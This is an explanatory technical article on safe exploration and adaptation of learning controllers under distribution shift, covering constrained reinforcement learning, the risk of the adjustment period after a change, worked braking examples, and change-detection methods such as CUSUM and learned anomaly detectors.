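# Safe exploration and adaptation under distribution shift in cyber-physical systems

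## Learning controllers, safety limits and changing conditions

Safe exploration and adaptation under distribution shift is a field of research on controllers that learn to operate physical equipment, such as cars, drones, robot arms or cooling plants, and must keep operating it safely when conditions change. After a change, part of what the controller learned is wrong. Correcting it takes new data, which come mostly from running the equipment. Meanwhile, the controller steers, brakes or opens valves based on outdated knowledge, and some of its actions may have unpredictable results. The adjustment period is the time from the change until the controller behaves safely again.

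### The control loop

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software controls through sensors and actuators. Actuators, such as motors, valves and brakes, turn commands into physical effects. The definition in the *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US standards agency NIST, adds that the system's functions are time-sensitive and that it may interact with people.

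In a car that keeps its distance from the car ahead, a radar measures the gap, software compares it with the desired gap and calculates a braking force, and the brakes apply that force. The radar then measures the new gap, and the process repeats. Engineers call this closed-loop control because the system acts on the same quantities it measures. For autonomous machines, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the software's part of the loop into an understanding stage, which turns raw sensor data into concepts such as "pedestrian", and a deciding stage, which predicts possible futures and chooses a course of action.

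A closed loop corrects many small errors without any learning. If the brakes are a little weaker than the software assumes, the gap ahead shrinks faster than expected, the next reading shows this, and the software brakes harder. Large errors are harder to correct because each decision starts from wherever the last one left the machine, and there is little time to respond. At 30 metres per second, a car travels three metres in a tenth of a second, so a reading that arrives that late gives a position three metres behind the car.

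### Learning by trial

An engineer designing a traditional controller derives the rule for choosing actions from a physical model of the machine, whereas in reinforcement learning, software finds the rule by trial and error. At each time step the learner, called the agent, is in some state, such as a position and a speed. It takes an action, such as applying a braking force, and receives a reward, a number that scores how well the task is going. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy, and it is often a neural network. The dynamics describe how the state and action determine the next state, usually with some randomness. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. The states, actions, dynamics and rewards together form a Markov decision process.

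The agent isn't told which actions are right, so it has to explore by taking actions whose results are uncertain. One common scheme, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action that looks best so far. A robot that decides ten times a second with ε at 0.05 takes a random action about every two seconds. Exploration can also be a side effect of learning, because each update changes the policy slightly and it may then choose actions it never chose before, even without added randomness.

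Exploration schemes like epsilon-greedy do not account for risk. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent exploring at random must enter a bad state before it can label that state as bad. They conclude that in high-risk settings no agent can avoid harm entirely without some outside knowledge, for example from demonstrations or a teacher.

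### A limit on the average and a limit at every step

A designer could discourage crashes by subtracting points from the reward, but would then have to decide how many minutes of delivery time a crash is worth. The standard model of safe reinforcement learning, the constrained Markov decision process, keeps the two apart. Alongside the reward *r* it has a cost *c*, which scores unsafe behaviour, and a limit *d* on the total cost:

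$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, *s* and *a* are the state and action at step *t*, *T* is the last step of the episode, and γ is the discount that shrinks later terms. 𝔼 is the average over all the ways an episode might go. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety limit and attribute the popularity of this one to convenience. Cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so an algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and apply ordinary methods, raising the weight whenever the policy exceeds the limit.

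In practice, the cost is often a count. The speed tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used set of test environments, assign a cost of 1 to each step above a speed limit and 0 to every other step. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) has costs for collisions, speeding, rising too high, touching the ground with the wrong limb and leaving a permitted region.

A limit on average cost can allow a policy to fail badly in a few episodes. In the navigation experiments of *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25. Suppose that each violation, a time step at which the system breaks a stated safety condition, adds 1 to the cost, and ignore discounting. A policy that commits 25 violations in every episode then meets the limit. So does a policy that commits none in 39 episodes out of 40 and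 violates the condition at all 1,000 steps of the other, since the average is still 25. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a limit of 25. One method in its comparison finished a navigation task with an average cost of 23.3, give or take as much as 11.4, and was counted as passing.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simple example. An agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and going right, which stops both. If average damage per episode may not exceed five units, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage averages exactly five units, but a third of its episodes exceed five and about one in twenty exceeds fifteen. If every episode must stay within five units, the best policy goes left five times and then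 right, and it earns the same average reward.

For many physical hazards the natural condition is stricter still. It applies at every step:

$$c(s_t,a_t)\le w \quad \text{for every } t, \text{ with probability } 1$$

where *w* is the most cost that any single step may carry. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the case of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. One release in mid-air ends the matter, and a thousand careful steps beforehand do nothing to offset it. An average lets good steps pay for bad ones.

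Limits on the average can still be useful. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the chance that an episode contains any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit of 0.01 therefore keeps that chance at or below 1%. A limit of 25 gives no useful bound, because no probability exceeds 1. Much of the weakness in the benchmark examples comes from the size of the budget. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) also make a practical case for averages on real robots in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*. Because simulators are imperfect and surroundings uncertain, they consider it impossible to rule out violations altogether. They propose bounding the expected damage instead, and for cars they suggest something like fewer than 0.1 major accidents per 100 million miles. The every-step limit is hard to guarantee. According to Zhao and colleagues, methods that enforce it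 throughout learning need either a great deal of prior knowledge about the environment or a safe policy to start from, and they explore less.

A method may guarantee a safe policy at the end of training without guaranteeing safe policies throughout learning, which is harmless in a simulator but dangerous on a road. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note that the usual algorithms for expected-cost limits generally give no guarantee during learning. Their own method bounds the violation during training with high probability, but the confidence falls as updates accumulate. For example, if each update has a one in ten thousand chance of breaking the bound, a thousand updates leave 90% confidence. They ran the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but the policies had learned in simulation, and the practical version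 of the method does not meet every assumption of the proof.

### What can change, and when

All these guarantees apply to particular dynamics. The formula averages over the episodes that the policy produces on one machine in one setting, so if either changes, a policy that previously met the limit may break it. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a controller was designed for or trained in and those it now meets. Researchers often call these conditions, such as friction, load or traffic, the context, and the controller may be unable to observe them directly.

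A distribution shift is a change in the rule that produces the data, so unfamiliar data alone are not enough. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step. The scene keeps changing, but there is no shift unless the rule changes, as it would if the obstacles started moving two cells at a time. The taxonomy lists five places where the rule can change. Two of them, the starting state and the way the hardware executes the policy, matter less here than the other three.

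*Changed sensing* means that the same situation produces different readings, for example because a loose camera mount shakes the image or fog comes down. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit. The system would read a comfortable room at 20 °C as 20 °F, well below freezing, and a heating controller would heat it further.

*Changed dynamics* means that the same action has a different effect, which can happen even when every sensor works correctly. For example, a car at 20 metres per second needs about 29 metres to brake to a stop on dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.7, but about 102 metres on packed snow, with a coefficient of 0.2.

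A *changed task or cost* leaves the machine and its readings unchanged. For example, if roadworks lower the speed limit from 100 to 60 kilometres per hour, driving at 80 becomes a violation at every step.

Changes also differ in how they unfold over time. When a tyre bursts or a gripper drops its load, the dynamics change from one time step to the next. Brake pads wear down over months, too slowly to notice from one day to the next. Other changes recur, such as those caused by rush-hour traffic or by hot afternoons at a cooling plant, and the controller may be able to reuse what it learned last time if it has retained it.

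It also matters when a shift occurs. Some shifts are present from the moment of deployment, as when the simulated floor had more grip than the warehouse floor. Engineers know when to be careful about these, and can start the robot slowly and keep people at a distance. Other shifts happen during operation, without warning, when the machine is already at full speed. One machine can face both kinds. A system can also fail within its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its designers claim it is safe. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe, whose domain excludes Chinese traffic signs but includes rare European ones that its software may still fail to handle because the training images contained so few of them.

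### Two research problems in one machine

Research on these questions developed separately. García and Fernández's survey gave the usual definition of safe reinforcement learning, which is learning policies that maximise expected return where it is important to keep reasonable performance or respect safety constraints during learning, deployment or both. They sorted the methods into those that change the goal, for instance by adding constraints, and those that change how the agent explores. They mention changing conditions only in passing, noting that a learned model may stop being accurate while a policy is running and that on physical systems the result can be fatal.

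A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift as separate entries among five research problems. It illustrated both with an office-cleaning robot. To explore safely, the robot should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Shift is a concern because habits the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. The two problems are separable in principle, since a policy that no longer learns can meet new conditions without exploring, and a robot can explore in a laboratory where nothing changes. Much of the paper's discussion of shift concerned systems that only make predictions, such as speech recognisers that stay confident in a noisy room.

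Safe exploration and distribution shift are hard to separate on a physical machine, partly because the machine cannot simply be reset after a failure. A simulated helicopter that crashes is back in the air at the start of the next episode, but a real one, as García and Fernández note, cannot recover on its own. Engineers therefore do as much exploring as they can in simulators or fenced-off areas. But Held and colleagues point out that a fenced-off robot meets no people and that no simulator matches reality exactly, so the robot may have to relearn once it leaves these settings. The standard protection against dangerous exploration thus creates a distribution shift that calls for more exploration.

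The machine also keeps moving while its software learns. A car on snow keeps sliding for the seconds the controller takes to gather evidence about friction. Stopping may not help either. Amodei and colleagues note that suddenly ceasing to act is far from passive for a machine carrying a heavy box.

Sometimes an agent can detect a change only by acting. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time and has an accurate camera. After a shift, it starts on the left 30% of the time and the camera image is mirrored. It still sees "left" 70% of the time, so its starting observations have the same distribution as before. The agent can detect the fault once it moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

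Held and colleagues were early in treating both problems on one robot arm. Their arm starts in a new environment with a low limit on its torque, the turning force of its joints, and the limit rises as the arm operates safely. The probability of a safety violation times the torque limit must stay within a fixed amount of tolerable damage. If that amount is 2 and the arm is likely to violate its safety condition in half of its trials, the torque limit is 4; at one trial in ten, it is 20. This rule assumes that a weaker machine does less harm, which is reasonable for an arm next to a glass but not for a drone, which falls if it has too little thrust. Later methods often use a component called a safety filter to check each action separately before the machine carries it out.

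## Why danger rises after a change

When conditions change, a learning controller has to detect the change, work out what is different, and adapt its behaviour. Tomashevskiy (2026) argues in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* that the critical risk often lies in this transient period. The reasoning is strong for sudden changes that affect what the machine is doing at the time, but weaker for hidden or gradual changes and for controllers that never adapt.

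### Three phases

The detecting phase lasts from the change until a monitor raises an alarm, so its length is the detection delay. Interpreting lasts from the alarm until the controller has a usable estimate of the new conditions, and adapting lasts from then until it behaves safely again. Let *T* be the average length of a phase in time steps and *v* the average number of violations per step during that phase. The expected number of violations in the whole adjustment period is then

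$$\mathbb{E}[V] = T_{\text{detect}}\,v_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{interpret}}\,v_{\text{interpret}} + T_{\text{adapt}}\,v_{\text{adapt}}$$

Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second and takes 3 seconds to detect a change. If 20% of its decisions during that time violate its safety condition, it commits 6 violations. Once it detects the change, it slows down and spends 5 seconds identifying what changed, with a violation rate of 10%, which adds 5 more. Relearning takes 40 seconds at a rate of 3% and adds 12. The rate is highest before detection, but relearning produces more than half of the 23 violations because it lasts so long. Halving the relearning time would prevent 6 violations, compared with 3 for halving the detection delay.

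The phases are not always separate, since some controllers adjust continuously and never raise an alarm. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the learner knows when each change occurs, which removes the detection phase. In its simulated robot tasks, violations still tended to rise at the start of a new task.

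A machine that rarely encounters a change may do most of its lifetime harm in ordinary operation, even if the minute after a change is much more dangerous than any other minute. For example, if the robot above violates its condition at one step in 2,000 during normal operation, it accumulates another 23 violations in about 77 minutes.

### A car on a slippery road

A car travelling at speed *v* on a surface with friction coefficient μ needs a distance of

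$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

to brake to a stop, where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. Take a car driving at 20 metres per second in fog, with sensors that see 40 metres ahead. A stationary obstacle could come into view at that distance at any time. On dry asphalt, with friction at 0.7, its stopping distance of about 29 metres leaves 11 to spare. Then the road turns slippery and friction falls to 0.3. The car now needs about 68 metres, and to stop within 40 it would have to slow to about 15 metres per second. The software has done nothing new, but a speed that was safe a moment ago is now unsafe.

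While the road is clear, each second the car delays slowing down adds to the risk of a collision. If an obstacle appears once an hour on average, each second at the old speed carries a 1 in 3,600 chance of a collision at about 13 metres per second. If the car takes 5 seconds to detect the change, 10 to identify it and 1.6 to brake to 15 metres per second, it is exposed for 16.6 seconds, and the chance of a collision is about 1 in 220. If it brakes as soon as it detects the change, without waiting to identify it, the chance falls to about 1 in 550.

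Once an obstacle is in view, every second of delay before braking uses up 20 metres:

| Delay before braking | Gap when braking starts | Impact speed, friction 0.7 | Impact speed, friction 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 40 m | stops in time | 13 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 30 m | stops in time | 15 m/s |
| 1 s | 20 m | 11 m/s | 17 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 10 m | 16 m/s | 18 m/s |
| 2 s | 0 m | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |

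On the dry road, the car can react half a second late and still avoid a collision, but on the slippery road it collides even if it reacts instantly, because it was already going too fast when the obstacle appeared. The most important delay here is therefore the time before the car detects that it needs to slow down, while the road is still clear.

### Four causes

After a change, the old policy keeps acting until the controller has enough new data to correct it. Tomashevskiy (2026) argues in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that failures often occur in systems that could adapt eventually but do not recover safe behaviour in time, and that late recovery leads to a burst of violations.

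The controller's safe set, the states or actions that current evidence certifies as safe, also dates from before the change. If the car's safe set on dry asphalt included driving at 20 metres per second with 40 metres of visible road, a check against that set would still approve it on ice. An outdated limit can still be much better than none. In Tomashevskiy's simulation of a car merging onto a highway under strongly shifting traffic, a learner without safety limits averaged 165 violations per evaluation. Fixed limits reduced this to 4.8, and limits that changed with conditions reduced it to 1.6. The last figure is probably optimistic, because the detector could read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator.

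Uncertainty is highest just after the change because there are few data on the new conditions. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. If a single friction reading is typically off by 0.1, the average of 4 readings is typically off by 0.05 and the average of 100 by 0.01. Old data make the estimate worse. Suppose the car takes ten friction readings a second and averages the last 100. One second after it reaches the slippery stretch, 90 of those readings are near 0.7 and 10 are near 0.3, so the average is 0.66. The car calculates a stopping distance of 31 metres when the true one is 68. A naive error estimate based on 100 readings would put the average within about 0.01 of the true value, but the average is off by 0.36.

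That example assumes that the car gets useful friction readings, but learning about the new conditions may require risky actions. Braking gently, at a tenth of *g*, works about equally well on both surfaces, so it mostly shows that the friction coefficient is at least 0.1. To find the limit, the car has to brake hard enough to risk a skid. In control theory, inputs provide persistent excitation if they vary enough to reveal a system's unknown parameters. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) notes that providing it can conflict with keeping the system steady, and that informative actions may temporarily worsen performance.

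This last cause is the least general of the four. Vernade and colleagues add that many adaptive controllers have strong guarantees without persistent excitation, because they learn only what the task requires. To stop from 20 metres per second within 40 metres, the car only needs to know whether the friction coefficient is at least 0.51. One test of the brakes at that level, with nothing behind or ahead, would show whether it is.

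### Harm from exploring and harm from carrying on

Harm from exploration is the harm that a policy causes while collecting experience. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) distinguishes it from the policy's safety after training. A policy can also cause harm by continuing to act as it did before the change, as when a car drives onto ice without slowing from 20 metres per second. Both kinds of harm can occur in the same adjustment period, but they call for different remedies. Switching off learning prevents harm from exploration but may prolong the harm from unchanged behaviour.

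Held and colleagues built this distinction into the rule for their robot arm's torque limit. The rule starts from the measured share of time steps at which the current policy violates its safety condition. It then adds separate predictions of how much that share could rise when the torque limit changes and when learning updates the policy. For policy updates, they assume the worst case, that every changed action becomes unsafe. With the update size they used for relearning in the new environment, this allows for a rise of about 13 percentage points per update.

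They tested the rule in a simulation where the arm's masses and damping were 10 to 100 times smaller than in training. With a fixed, high torque limit, the arm's expected damage was highest in the first rounds of learning, when the policy was still poor. An arm that started with low torque stayed within the damage limit. Removing either prediction from the rule made the arm exceed the limit, so measuring only the current policy's harm was not enough in this setting. They also had a real robot swirl a full cup of almonds for about eight minutes at a time. Over five trials, it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with their method and 18.2 without torque limits.

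Whether learning is worth its risk depends partly on how long the new conditions last. Suppose the old policy would violate a safety constraint at 5% of steps, while a learner violates it at 15% of steps for the first 100 steps and at 1% afterwards. After 100 steps, the learner has caused 15 violations and the old policy would have caused 5. From then on, the learner causes 0.04 fewer violations per step, so the totals are equal at step 350. If conditions change again before then, learning has caused more violations than it prevented.

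### Where the claim fails

Some faults have no effect at first. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) describes an actuator that weakens while the current task hardly uses it, so ordinary operation may give no information about the fault. A car that has lost the top half of its braking force, for example, may make gentle stops for weeks without a violation, until it needs an emergency stop. The danger then depends on when the task changes, and the weeks right after the fault are the safest.

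Slow drift has no distinct moment of change. If wear reduces a car's strongest braking from 0.7 *g* by 0.01 *g* each week, the car can still stop from 20 metres per second within 40 metres for the first 19 weeks, but not from week 20 onward. The drift causes no burst of violations when it starts, and a monitor that compares each week with the one before measures a difference of only 0.01 *g*. A controller that keeps learning may adapt quickly enough to stay safe throughout. Coursey and colleagues, who studied only abrupt changes, expect subtle ones to need less adaptation but to be harder to detect.

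If a policy is frozen, meaning it no longer learns, the adjustment period after a change may never end. Vernade and colleagues trained a policy to make a simulated robot, the Half-Cheetah, run as fast as possible, then froze it. After 200,000 steps of deployment, they halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might. Performance dropped sharply because the policy's torques did not allow for the lower friction, and the policy continued to perform poorly. The experiment did not measure safety, but safety violations can persist in the same way. If a frozen policy running at ten steps a second violates its safety condition at 5% of steps after a change, it commits about 30 violations a minute for as long as it runs.

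### Measuring the adjustment period

An average over a controller's whole life can hide a burst of violations after a change, just as a limit on average cost can allow a few disastrous episodes. For example, a controller might run for a million steps, about 28 hours at ten steps a second, under a limit of one violation per thousand steps. If conditions change once and the controller violates its safety condition at 60% of the next 500 steps, that makes 300 violations. A rate of 1 in 5,000 at all other steps adds about 200. The lifetime average is then one violation per 2,000 steps, half of what the limit allows, even though the rate was 3,000 times its usual level for 50 seconds.

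Wibowo and colleagues therefore measure performance around each change. They first rescale it so that 0 is the worst possible level and 1 the best, which lets them treat success rates and costs alike. They then choose a window before the change and a window after it, and report several quantities:

- *Immediate impact* is the difference between the last measurement before the change and the first one after it, before the controller has learned anything from the new conditions.
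- *Minimum performance* is the lowest level in the later window. Subtracting it from the average before the change gives the largest later loss.
- *Recovery time* runs from the change until performance, having passed its lowest point, reaches a target that is the same for every method. A run that needs to recover and never reaches the target counts as the full length of the window.
- *Final level* is the performance at the end of the window.

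They tested these measures on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal on a 30 by 30 grid with ten obstacles. After 250 episodes, they shifted the agent's view of its surroundings by one cell in each direction and let it keep learning for another 150. The success rate of DQN, a standard algorithm that learns how valuable each action is, averaged 0.958 before the change and fell as low as 0.168 after it. Recovery to the target of 0.9 took an average of 128 of the 150 episodes, and the final success rate averaged 0.612.

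By contrast, the immediate impact averaged just −0.016 over five runs, but a drop of that size means that at least four of them failed in the first episode after the change. Each success rate was an average over the previous 50 episodes, so a single new failure could lower it by at most 0.02. For safety, it would be better to count violations in each episode, or over even shorter periods, without smoothing.

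Wibowo and colleagues also combine most of these quantities, but not the immediate impact, into a single score between 0 and 1. This score can hide a burst of failures too. If a controller with a perfect record fails in each of the first ten episodes after a change and then succeeds in the remaining 140, it scores 0.97. That may be fair if each failure is a warehouse robot arriving late, but not if each is a car crash.

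The measures also require that no other change occurs within the windows. The driving experiment in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint* could not meet this requirement because conditions switched at about every second step. The unprotected learner's violation rate was almost the same in the first 1,000 steps after a switch (6.9%) as 3,000 to 5,000 steps after one (7.0%), so the experiment cannot show whether an isolated change causes a burst of violations.

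## Detecting that conditions have changed

A monitor can detect a change by comparing what a model of the machine predicts with what the sensors measure. The residual is the measured value minus the predicted value. If the model predicts that braking will slow a car by 3 metres per second every second, and the car slows by only 2.6, the residual is −0.4. Residuals are rarely zero even when conditions haven't changed, because sensors are noisy and roads are uneven, so the monitor has to distinguish ordinary noise from a lasting change in the distribution of the residuals.

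### From residuals to an alarm

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a fixed limit. Walter Shewhart used charts of this kind for quality control in factories. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection* that such charts can be very slow to detect small changes because they ignore all earlier measurements. Suppose the residuals are normally Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To get one false alarm per million steps, the limit must be about 4.75. If a change then raises the mean to 1, a residual exceeds the limit only about once in 11,000 steps, which is more than nine minutes at 20 readings a second.

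In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive readings. His method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running score. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the standard form:

$$S_0=0,\qquad S_n=\max\Big(0,\;S_{n-1}+\ln\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\Big)$$

Here *x* is the latest residual, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are its probability densities under the old and new conditions. The logarithm is positive if the residual fits the new conditions better and negative if it fits the old ones better. The monitor adds this logarithm to the score, resets the score to zero if it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold.

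For Gaussian residuals with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean rises from 0 to δ, the logarithm simplifies to δ*x* − δ²/2. If δ is 1, the monitor just subtracts 0.5 from each residual and adds the result to the score:

| Residual | Evidence | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Under the old conditions the evidence averages −0.5 per step, which keeps the score near zero. After the change it averages +0.5, so the score climbs. Without the reset at zero, an hour of normal driving would take the score down to about −36,000, and it would take another hour under the new conditions for the score to return to zero.

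### The shortest possible delay

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Gary Lorden, a statistician at Caltech, worked out in 1971 how good this trade-off can be. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, much of his early work on detecting changes came from collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Lorden judged a method by its average delay in the worst case, whatever the time of the change and whatever the readings before it. If a method must run for an average of at least *M* steps between false alarms, the least delay it can achieve is roughly

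$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln M}{D(p_1\,\|\,p_0)},\qquad D(p_1\,\|\,p_0)=\int p_1(x)\,\ln\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\,dx$$

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions. It is the average evidence that one reading contributes after the change, so it is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, explains the formula by noting that the monitor needs ln *M* units of evidence before it may raise an alarm, and each reading supplies *D* units on average. Lorden showed that CUSUM achieves this delay as false alarms become very rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that no method beats CUSUM on Lorden's measure at any false-alarm rate.

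For the Gaussian residuals above, *D* is δ²/2. Suppose the monitor takes 20 readings a second and is allowed one false alarm per million steps, or about one every 14 hours. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. For a shift of one standard deviation, *D* is 0.5, so detection takes about 13.8/0.5 ≈ 28 steps, or 1.4 seconds. For a shift of half a standard deviation, *D* is 0.125, and detection takes about 110 steps, or 5.5 seconds. A car at 20 metres per second covers 28 metres in the first case and 110 in the second.

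Halving the shift quadruples the delay, whereas making false alarms ten times rarer adds less than five steps in the first case. Small shifts are therefore a harder problem than strict limits on false alarms. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see in the data. At one false alarm per million steps, CUSUM would need about 2,800 readings, or 2.3 minutes, to detect it.

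These figures assume that the designer knows both distributions. The old one can be estimated from normal operation, but the new one depends on what goes wrong. A CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation, with its threshold at 13.8, takes roughly 220 steps to detect a shift of half that size, which is twice the optimal delay. If the shift is only 0.3 standard deviations, the evidence averages −0.2 per step even after the change, so the score reaches the threshold only by chance, after about four minutes on average. A CUSUM designed for that shift would take 15 seconds.

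The formula also assumes that successive readings are independent, but a gust of wind or a stretch of rough road affects many readings in a row. If the correlation between neighbouring residuals is 0.5 and halves with each further step, chance deviations last longer, and a threshold meant to give one false alarm every 14 hours gives roughly one a minute. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe extensions to dependent readings and to partly unknown distributions. The basic theory also assumes a single abrupt change that lasts, so it does not cover intermittent faults or wear that builds up over months.

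### Detectors for learned controllers

A learned controller may have dozens of sensor readings but no exact model of the system and no list of likely faults. Researchers therefore train detectors on data from normal operation and test whether the anomaly scores rise after a simulated change. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen moment after the change scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two perfectly.

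One approach learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, then uses the prediction error as the score. PEDM, one such detector, makes predictions with several neural networks and takes the smallest error. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) presents a much simpler detector. For each sensor reading, it calculates only two features from the last ten values, their average and a measure of how closely the latest value resembles the others. An isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, turns these features into a score. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER, an earlier detector that calculates 794 features.

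In tests on a simulated cart that balances a pole and a simulated two-jointed arm, with added noise that was correlated from step to step, DEEDEE's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.96, and it beat PEDM in 23 of 24 tests. PEDM did better in the four tests that severely altered the arm's actions or applied an outside force, scoring between 0.95 and 0.99 while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72. DEEDEE probably did worse there because it does not use the actions. It therefore has no direct way to check whether an action had its usual effect, which is the check that matters for a car on ice.

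AUROC also doesn't measure how quickly a detector raises an alarm. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured both AUROC and alarm delay in *OOD-RL-Bench*, using a simulated lunar lander with a fixed policy. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps, then introduced nine kinds of anomaly at step 166, with 20 flights for each. If a detector never raised an alarm, they recorded a delay of 334 steps, the rest of the flight. PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but its average delay was 272 steps. Its alarm threshold was the highest score from a set of normal flights, and few scores exceeded it. A detector that summarises recent readings with time-series features had an average AUROC of 0.839 and an average delay of 49 steps.

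| Change to the lander | Detector | AUROC | Average delay (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy sensors | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Larger movement at every step | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Larger movement at every step | Time-series features | 0.899 | 27 |
| Movement growing over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Movement growing over 200 steps | Time-series features | 0.799 | 81 |
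| Larger movement only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

Sensor faults were easy to detect, but changes in dynamics were much harder. Larger changes were also easier to detect than smaller ones. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when the lander moved 2.2 times as far as normal at each step, but only 0.608 when it moved 1.15 times as far.

CUSUM came last, with an AUROC of 0.495. This does not contradict Lorden and Moustakides, because the benchmark's version adds up how far a single summary number exceeds its normal average, without using the likelihoods that the optimality proof requires. The normal data also fit the theory badly. In undisturbed flights, CUSUM and several other detectors tended to score later steps higher than earlier ones, probably because a landing goes through different phases. The ranking comes from one simulated lander and one policy, and could be quite different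 on another machine.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia et al., 2024) introduces Sentinel, a monitor for robot arms that detects signs that the policy is failing, whether or not the surroundings are unfamiliar. A generative policy samples a short plan of actions from a learned distribution, carries out the first few and then samples a new plan. Successive plans overlap in time, so Sentinel compares the distributions they come from. If the plans pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, the distributions differ sharply. Sentinel adds up these differences over a run and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold based on successful runs. Because a robot can also carry out a wrong plan consistently, a second component, a vision-language model, assesses from video whether the robot is making progress.

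*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports 20 runs in which a real robot pushed a chair, ten of which failed. The consistency check caught eight of the failures and the vision-language model caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm in the ten successful runs. Detection took 9.6 seconds on average, which may be fine for a chair but is far too long for a car. Agia sets the consistency check's threshold using conformal prediction, which uses past examples to limit false alarms in conditions like those of the calibration runs but does not guarantee that the monitor catches failures. The real robot had only ten calibration runs, which are too few to support a 5% limit on false alarms, because a new run under the same conditions has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding all ten scores.

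A short detection delay means little unless the false-alarm rate is also known. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two simulated agents, a speaker that knew the goal and a listener that had to move to it. After 20,000 episodes, they changed which goal earned the reward. A detector that tracked a moving average of the agents' returns raised its first alarm an average of 104 episodes later across three training runs. A more elaborate detector, which measured how abruptly the moving average was changing, took 251 episodes.

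But the faster detector raised an average of 298 false alarms before the change, or one every 67 episodes. An alarm within about 100 episodes of any given moment was therefore likely by chance. Its alarms became no more frequent after the change, so the result is little evidence that it detected the change. The slower detector raised about 11 false alarms in the same 20,000 episodes, which makes an alarm after 251 episodes much more informative. A third version, which tested the raw returns, gave no false alarms but missed the change in two of the three runs and took more than 18,000 episodes to detect it in the other.

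### Changes that only exploration reveals

Every detector above depends on data that the policy produces. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to avoid a steep ramp, and an oil leak makes the ramp slippery. The robot's data won't reflect the leak until its usual route closes and it takes the ramp. A good policy makes this problem worse because it rarely chooses actions that look poor, so it gathers little evidence about whether their outcomes have changed.

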